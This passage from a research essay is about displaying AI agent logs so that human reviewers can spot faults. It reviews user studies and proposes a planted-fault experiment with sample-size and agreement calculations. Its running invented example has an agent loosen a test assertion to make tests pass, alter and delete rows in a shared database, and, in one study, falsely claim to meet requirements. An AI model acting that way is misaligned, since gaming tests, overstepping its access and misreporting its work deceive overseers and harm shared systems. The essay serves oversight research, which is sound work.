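| Make the tests pass | Loosened an assertion in test_dates.py; tests pass |
| Clean up and hand over | Deleted rows from the shared staging database, restored staging.env and opened a pull request |

The intention can go on a second line, since reviewers still need it. If there isn't room for every change, the label should start with the ones that are hardest to undo and give the number left out, such as "and 6 other changes". Anthropic (2026) describes a "focus view" for Claude Code that reduces tool calls to a one-line summary with counts of changed lines. These counts help with file edits, but they leave out a migration that alters a database without changing a line in the project.

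### Keeping irreversible actions visible

A reviewer in a hurry may skim even a good label, so actions that are hard to undo should have their own rows, which stay visible when their group is collapsed and at every level above it.

A cautious rule for choosing these actions is to show every change outside the project unless the designer knows how to reverse it. Searching for known dangerous commands is less cautious and not enough, because the patterns described earlier would miss both database changes. In the invented run, the cautious rule would select the migration (12), the deletion (19), the push (22), the pull request (23) and the post to the team channel (24). The top level would have 10 rows, five for groups and five for actions, and the reviewer would see both database changes without opening a group. If an agent sent 200 similar messages, the display could combine them in one row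 that gives the number.

Error marks don't reliably reveal irreversible actions, because those actions usually succeed. The marks can also disappear when a group is closed. In Claude Code's spans, a failed execution has an error status but the tool call above it does not. If a display colours each row by its own status, the reviewer can't see the failure until they open the lowest level. A closed group should show the most serious mark of anything inside it.

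### One number for each action

Reviewers can move between views only if they can recognise the same action in each. The simplest way to allow this is to number the actions in log order and use the same numbers in every view. For example, a view of the actions that used a database would show actions 12 and 19, and the reviewer could tell that six other actions came between them. If an action appears in two groups, the repeated number shows that the agent performed it only once.

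Sun and colleagues keep the same evidence IDs in the original log and the grouped version. They also number the behaviors, but those numbers give the order only within one task, so a reader has to use positions in the original log to order behaviors from different tasks.

OpenTelemetry gives each span a permanent ID, but an ID like "051581bf3cb55c13" is hard to remember or mention to a colleague. A display can store that ID and show a short number beside it.

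The harness should number each action when the agent makes the call, before sending the record anywhere. By default, Claude Code keeps working if the system that collects its telemetry is unreachable, and discards the records without reporting an error. If the collecting system numbered the records as they arrived, the numbers would show no gap where records were lost mid-run. If the harness numbered them, a reviewer who saw action 18 followed by action 20 would know that one was missing.

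## Testing whether a grouping helps reviewers

Only an experiment with people can show whether reviewers would choose the right groups and recognise a fault after opening one. A count of the actions they have to open doesn't measure either. No published experiment seems to give reviewers the same runs grouped by subgoal, by time and by resource. The closest evidence comes from two studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran after watching 12 people use Magentic-UI.

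### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

In the earlier of the two, 12 people looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer to a question was correct. Each run came with one of three summaries:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main steps in order, joined by arrows, with a frame around any steps it repeated
- **Citation:** a short text that gave the answer and the reasons for it, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots
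- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements that a correct answer had to meet, and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests

The full log was always available too. Each person judged three answers with each summary, two wrong and one right. They could also say they had too little information to decide, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

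| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The figures for wrong answers are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so only six judgments separate the best summary from the worst. Each summary was also tested on different tasks, so the flowchart would look worse than it is if the errors in its tasks happened to be harder to find. The difference in tasks also affects the times, which include the time participants spent thinking aloud and typing.

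The researchers wrote the summaries by hand. They ticked a requirement whenever it was recorded as met in the agent's log, even if the agent had not met it. The checklist that people did best with could therefore contain false ticks.

The flowchart was a little like grouping by time, because it kept the steps in order, and the specification was a little like grouping by subgoal when the subgoals come from the task. But neither sorted the agent's actions into groups, and no summary was organised by resource. The specification also listed assumptions that the flowchart left out, and that extra information may have mattered more than the arrangement.

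### Why a sensible process was persuasive

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows that the agent searched a website, opened a suitable page and compared the results. But the error may be inside one of those steps, such as when the agent misread the page. One participant said that the flowchart would reveal an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption.

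The invented run would pass the same test. A competent developer would also run the tests, change the code, run the tests again and open a pull request, and a summary at that level of detail would leave out the loosened assertion.

Evidence could persuade participants as much as a sensible process did. Some accepted a wrong answer because the summary offered a screenshot for each claim, and several didn't look at every screenshot.

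Participants still needed to see the agent's process. One caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, as the task required. With the specification, people found it hard to see how the pieces fitted together, and one called the context "very torn apart". They went back to the full log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. The citation summary could present steps out of order, which one participant said made checking harder, because a reader who finds an early error normally knows that everything after it is unreliable.

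Eight of the 12 participants ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer. They put the full Magentic-UI log first and the flowchart last. But when all 12 ranked the displays by overall preference, the full log came last, so people may avoid the display they consider most helpful for checking.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the log. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot, and a requirement could be marked as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants, who had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

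The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Log only | With checklist | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
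| Time, when the participant caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the participant accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The first two intervals include zero, so the true effect could be zero, and the third only just excludes zero. The time saving is also smaller across all the answers (233 seconds compared with 221, g = −0.29).

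The small gain in accuracy with the checklist came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants rejected two right answers when they used the log and none when they used the checklist. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. These counts are calculated from the published percentages and ratings.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed an error. With the checklist, they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23). The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed, since some of them again reflected a false claim by the agent. They also point out that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which few reviewers would do at work and which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

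Neither study compared subgoal, time and resource groupings, but they show why a trial of groupings has to count the faults people find. Measuring only speed and confidence would have made the checklist look like a success.

### Looking up a fact and noticing a fault

Most other studies of log displays have tested whether people can look things up, as in "Which packages did the agent install?" The reader knows what to search for and can stop after finding it. "Did the agent do anything I need to undo?" is harder, because the reader has to notice that something is wrong before knowing where to look.

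Zhao and colleagues tested AgentGUI on eight people, who answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs. The questions covered the agent's activity, its use of time, its files, its commands and any problems in the run, and the quiz gave guidance on where to find the information. Participants used AgentGUI for one run and an existing viewer, Hermes Dashboard, for the other. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% pulled the dashboard's average down. AgentGUI's speed advantage was largest, at 74 seconds per question, on questions about the files the agent had produced. This is consistent with a separate view of files being helpful, but the two interfaces differ in many other ways.

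The gap was much wider when Jyu and colleagues tested Graphectory Viewer. Five people had ten minutes to find five things in a set of 25 runs, such as a run that repeated a command at least 20 times or one with a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. They gave 2 correct answers in 25 attempts (8%) with a text viewer and 21 (84%) with Graphectory Viewer.

Everyone used the text viewer first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The tasks also suited a graph that shows each repeated command as a single node. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. None of the five tasks involved judging whether the agent had done anything wrong.

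The evidence for TraceView is even weaker, because Sajadi and colleagues collected only ratings from their five researchers. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for whether TraceView was more efficient than raw logs. The researchers' ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5.

*AgentStepper (2026)* describes an experiment that included both kinds of task. AgentStepper is a debugger for coding agents that shows each change to the code as the agent makes it, with a one-sentence summary of each event. Six people used it and six used ordinary logs. Median scores on 14 questions about a run were almost the same, at 67% with the debugger and 64% with the logs. Participants then looked for the bug that had made an agent fail. They found it in 6 of 10 attempts with the debugger and 2 of 12 with the logs.

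In one of those failures, a tool returned a message saying it had changed a file, but it hadn't. The log contained the tool's message, while the debugger showed that the file was unchanged. A display that shows the evidence revealing a fault can therefore make the fault much easier to find, even if it makes looking things up only a little easier.

That result needs repeating with more people. The researchers report a statistically significant difference for each of the two bugs, but each comparison was three successes in five against one in six. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a p-value of 0.24. The participants also knew there was a bug to find, whereas a reviewer doesn't.

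### Tests with planted faults

Peng and Li's evaluation of their prototype comes closest to testing resource grouping. Twelve people examined three scenarios in which an agent did something plausibly useful but risky. In one, it edited a file that controls how the user's command line starts. In another, it finished the task but left a network port open and a program running in the background. Participants were better at identifying risky actions with the prototype than with a written summary and a simplified log.

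The prototype had five views, including a timeline, a map of resources and a list of every lasting change, and any of them could have produced the benefit. Each participant also saw every scenario in both displays, and someone who has found the open port once will remember it the second time. Varying the order stops this from favouring one display, but a real difference is still harder to detect.

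Suh and colleagues compared their Atlas workspace, which shows an agent's decisions as a branching tree, with a chat window and a file viewer. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run in each. For making the agent's decisions clear, they gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 and the chat window 3.8, although both contained the same decisions. Suh and colleagues caution that ratings cannot show whether people check a run more accurately.

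Six of the participants then used Atlas for about a week, and one of them found an agent's failure with it. The chat summary suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. Another participant had doubts about a view that clustered documents by theme, because it was unclear what the clusters were based on. Reviewers may have the same doubts about subgoal groups that a language model produced.

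*DiscoveryAgent (2026)* uses a cleaner measure of fault-finding. The researchers planted errors in a paper about an agent's research run and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four could also question an AI system with access to the run's records. Reviewers with the AI system found 3.50 errors on average, and those without it found 0.25. The experiment tested AI assistance rather than a way of grouping actions, but it shows that researchers can use planted errors to tell a useful aid from a useless one, even with few reviewers.

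The reviewers with AI assistance reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 may have included both false alarms and real errors that nobody had planted, and an experimenter needs experts to tell them apart.

### An experiment on the grouping itself

A trial that varied only the grouping could work like this:

1. Collect runs of ordinary tasks, long enough to need grouping, and have experts check that they contain no serious fault.
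2. Make a second version of each run with one planted fault. Across the collection, include mistakes within one action, mistakes that spread, missing steps, unstated assumptions and side effects.
3. Display every version in four ways: by subgoal, by time, by resource, and as a plain numbered list.
4. Show each reviewer only one version of a run, in one display. Rotate the displays so that each version appears equally often in all four.
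5. Ask whether the reviewer would accept the result. A reviewer who would not has to point to the faulty action or name the missing step.
6. Record the time taken, the reviewer's confidence and the groups the reviewer opened.

Planting a fault by editing the log can leave contradictions that reveal the fault. It is better to change one action and let the agent continue from there, so that the later results are real. Missing steps are easier to plant, because the experimenter can leave the log unchanged and add a requirement to the task description that the agent never carried out.

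The three groupings should have similar numbers of groups, and their labels should follow the same rule. Otherwise a grouping might do better just because its labels were more informative. The people or software writing the labels should not be told where the fault is.

Half of the runs contain a fault, so a person who rejected runs at random would be right about half the time. Reviewers therefore have to locate the fault. The record of which groups they opened helps to explain why they missed one. In the invented run, some reviewers might never open the group with the migration, which would suggest a problem with the label. Others might open it and see nothing wrong, in which case they need more context.

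Without clean runs, a display that made people suspicious of everything would appear to work well. Suppose that display A leads reviewers to catch 65% of faults and to reject 40% of clean runs, while display B leads them to catch 55% and reject 10%. If 100 runs in 1,000 have a fault, the results are:

| Display | Faults caught | Clean runs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
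| A | 65 | 360 | 15% |
| B | 55 | 90 | 38% |

Reviewers using display A catch ten more faults but also raise 270 more false alarms. Checking those false alarms might be worthwhile for runs that touch a bank's payment system and a waste of time for runs that tidy up documentation.

Comparing review times only when people caught the fault, as in the −0.65 result above, can mislead if one display helps people catch the hard faults, which take longer. The experimenter should report the time for every review. The trial would probably also overstate how many faults people catch at work, because someone who expects a fault in every second run is likely to look harder.

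### How many judgments it would take

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants caught about half of the wrong answers, so 50% is a reasonable starting point. Suppose that a better grouping would raise this to 65%. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of judgments needed for each grouping is then approximately:

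n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.50 and 0.65:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 judgments per grouping, while telling 50% from 80% takes about 36. The checklist study had 24 wrong answers per interface, so it had an 80% chance of finding an improvement only if the detection rate rose from 50% to about 85%. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit that would matter in practice.

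The formula assumes independent judgments, but a careful reviewer tends to do well on every run. If each person judges m faulty runs and the correlation between one person's judgments is r, the experimenter should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With five faulty runs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the 170 judgments become 238 and the trial needs 48 reviewers per grouping instead of 34. The trial needs fewer reviewers if each one uses all the displays, because each person's results are then compared with their own.

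The trial also needs many different runs. Even if 170 people reviewed the invented run, the experimenter would learn very little about side effects beyond that one migration.

Finding out which grouping suits which fault takes more reviews, because each kind of fault needs its own 170 judgments under each grouping. Three groupings and five kinds of fault require 2,550 reviews of faulty runs. With as many reviews of clean runs, at ten minutes per review, that is 850 hours of reviewers' time, not counting reviews of the plain list. A smaller trial would test one prediction, such as that people catch more side effects when actions are grouped by resource than by subgoal. That takes 340 reviews of faulty runs and 340 of clean ones, or about 113 hours.

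### Measuring how alike two groupings are

Comparing a program's groups with groups made by people takes much less work. Two measures are useful for this, one for unbroken phases and one for scattered groups.

WindowDiff comes from research on dividing texts by topic. It slides a window along the run and counts how often the two divisions have a different number of boundaries inside the window. The window is usually half as long as the average phase in the reference division. A score of 0 means the divisions match.

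Suppose that a person divides the invented run after actions 4 and 20. The three phases average eight actions, so the window spans four gaps between actions, and it can take 20 positions. If a program cuts after 5 and 20 instead, the count differs at two positions. The program finds no boundary in gaps 1 to 4, where the person has one, and it finds one in gaps 5 to 8, where the person has none. The score is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. Other divisions score as follows:

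| Program's cuts | Positions that differ | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 and 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.00 |
| After 5 and 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 |
| No cuts | 8 of 20 | 0.40 |
| After 8 and 16 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |

WindowDiff treats a near miss as a small error, but it gives a better score to a program that makes no cuts than to one that divides the run into thirds. Anyone using it should therefore also report the score for no cuts.

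For scattered groups, the adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of actions. It asks whether two actions that share a group in one grouping also share a group in the other:

index = (T − E) ÷ (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. Each grouping also has its own count of pairs that are together, and M is the average of these two counts. E is the value of T expected by chance, which is the product of the two counts divided by the number of possible pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

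The 24 actions of the invented run make 276 pairs. The five subgoal groups put 56 pairs together, the seven resource groups put 37 together, and 14 pairs are together in both. So E is 56 × 37 ÷ 276, or 7.5, and M is 46.5. The index is (14 − 7.5) ÷ (46.5 − 7.5), or 0.17. Without the adjustment for chance, the two groupings would seem to agree on 76% of pairs, largely because any two groupings of this size keep most pairs apart.

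The same calculation gives 0.36 for subgoals and thirds of time, and 0.04 for resources and thirds of time. An experimenter could use these figures to choose runs where the groupings differ. If an agent finishes one subgoal before it starts the next, the subgoal and time groupings will be nearly identical, and adding more reviewers would not help show which works better. The index could also measure how far two people agree when they divide the same run into subgoals, which the kurtosis figures for hierarchical task analysis could not. But it requires each action to be in exactly one group.

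Neither measure shows whether a grouping helps people find faults. Suppose a program copies the five subgoal groups exactly, including the eight actions under "get the tests running". It scores 1, but the migration is as hard to spot as in the original. If the program gives the migration its own group, the score falls to 0.92, although the fault is much easier to see. Both measures also ignore labels, so a grouping gets the same score whether or not a label mentions the shared database.
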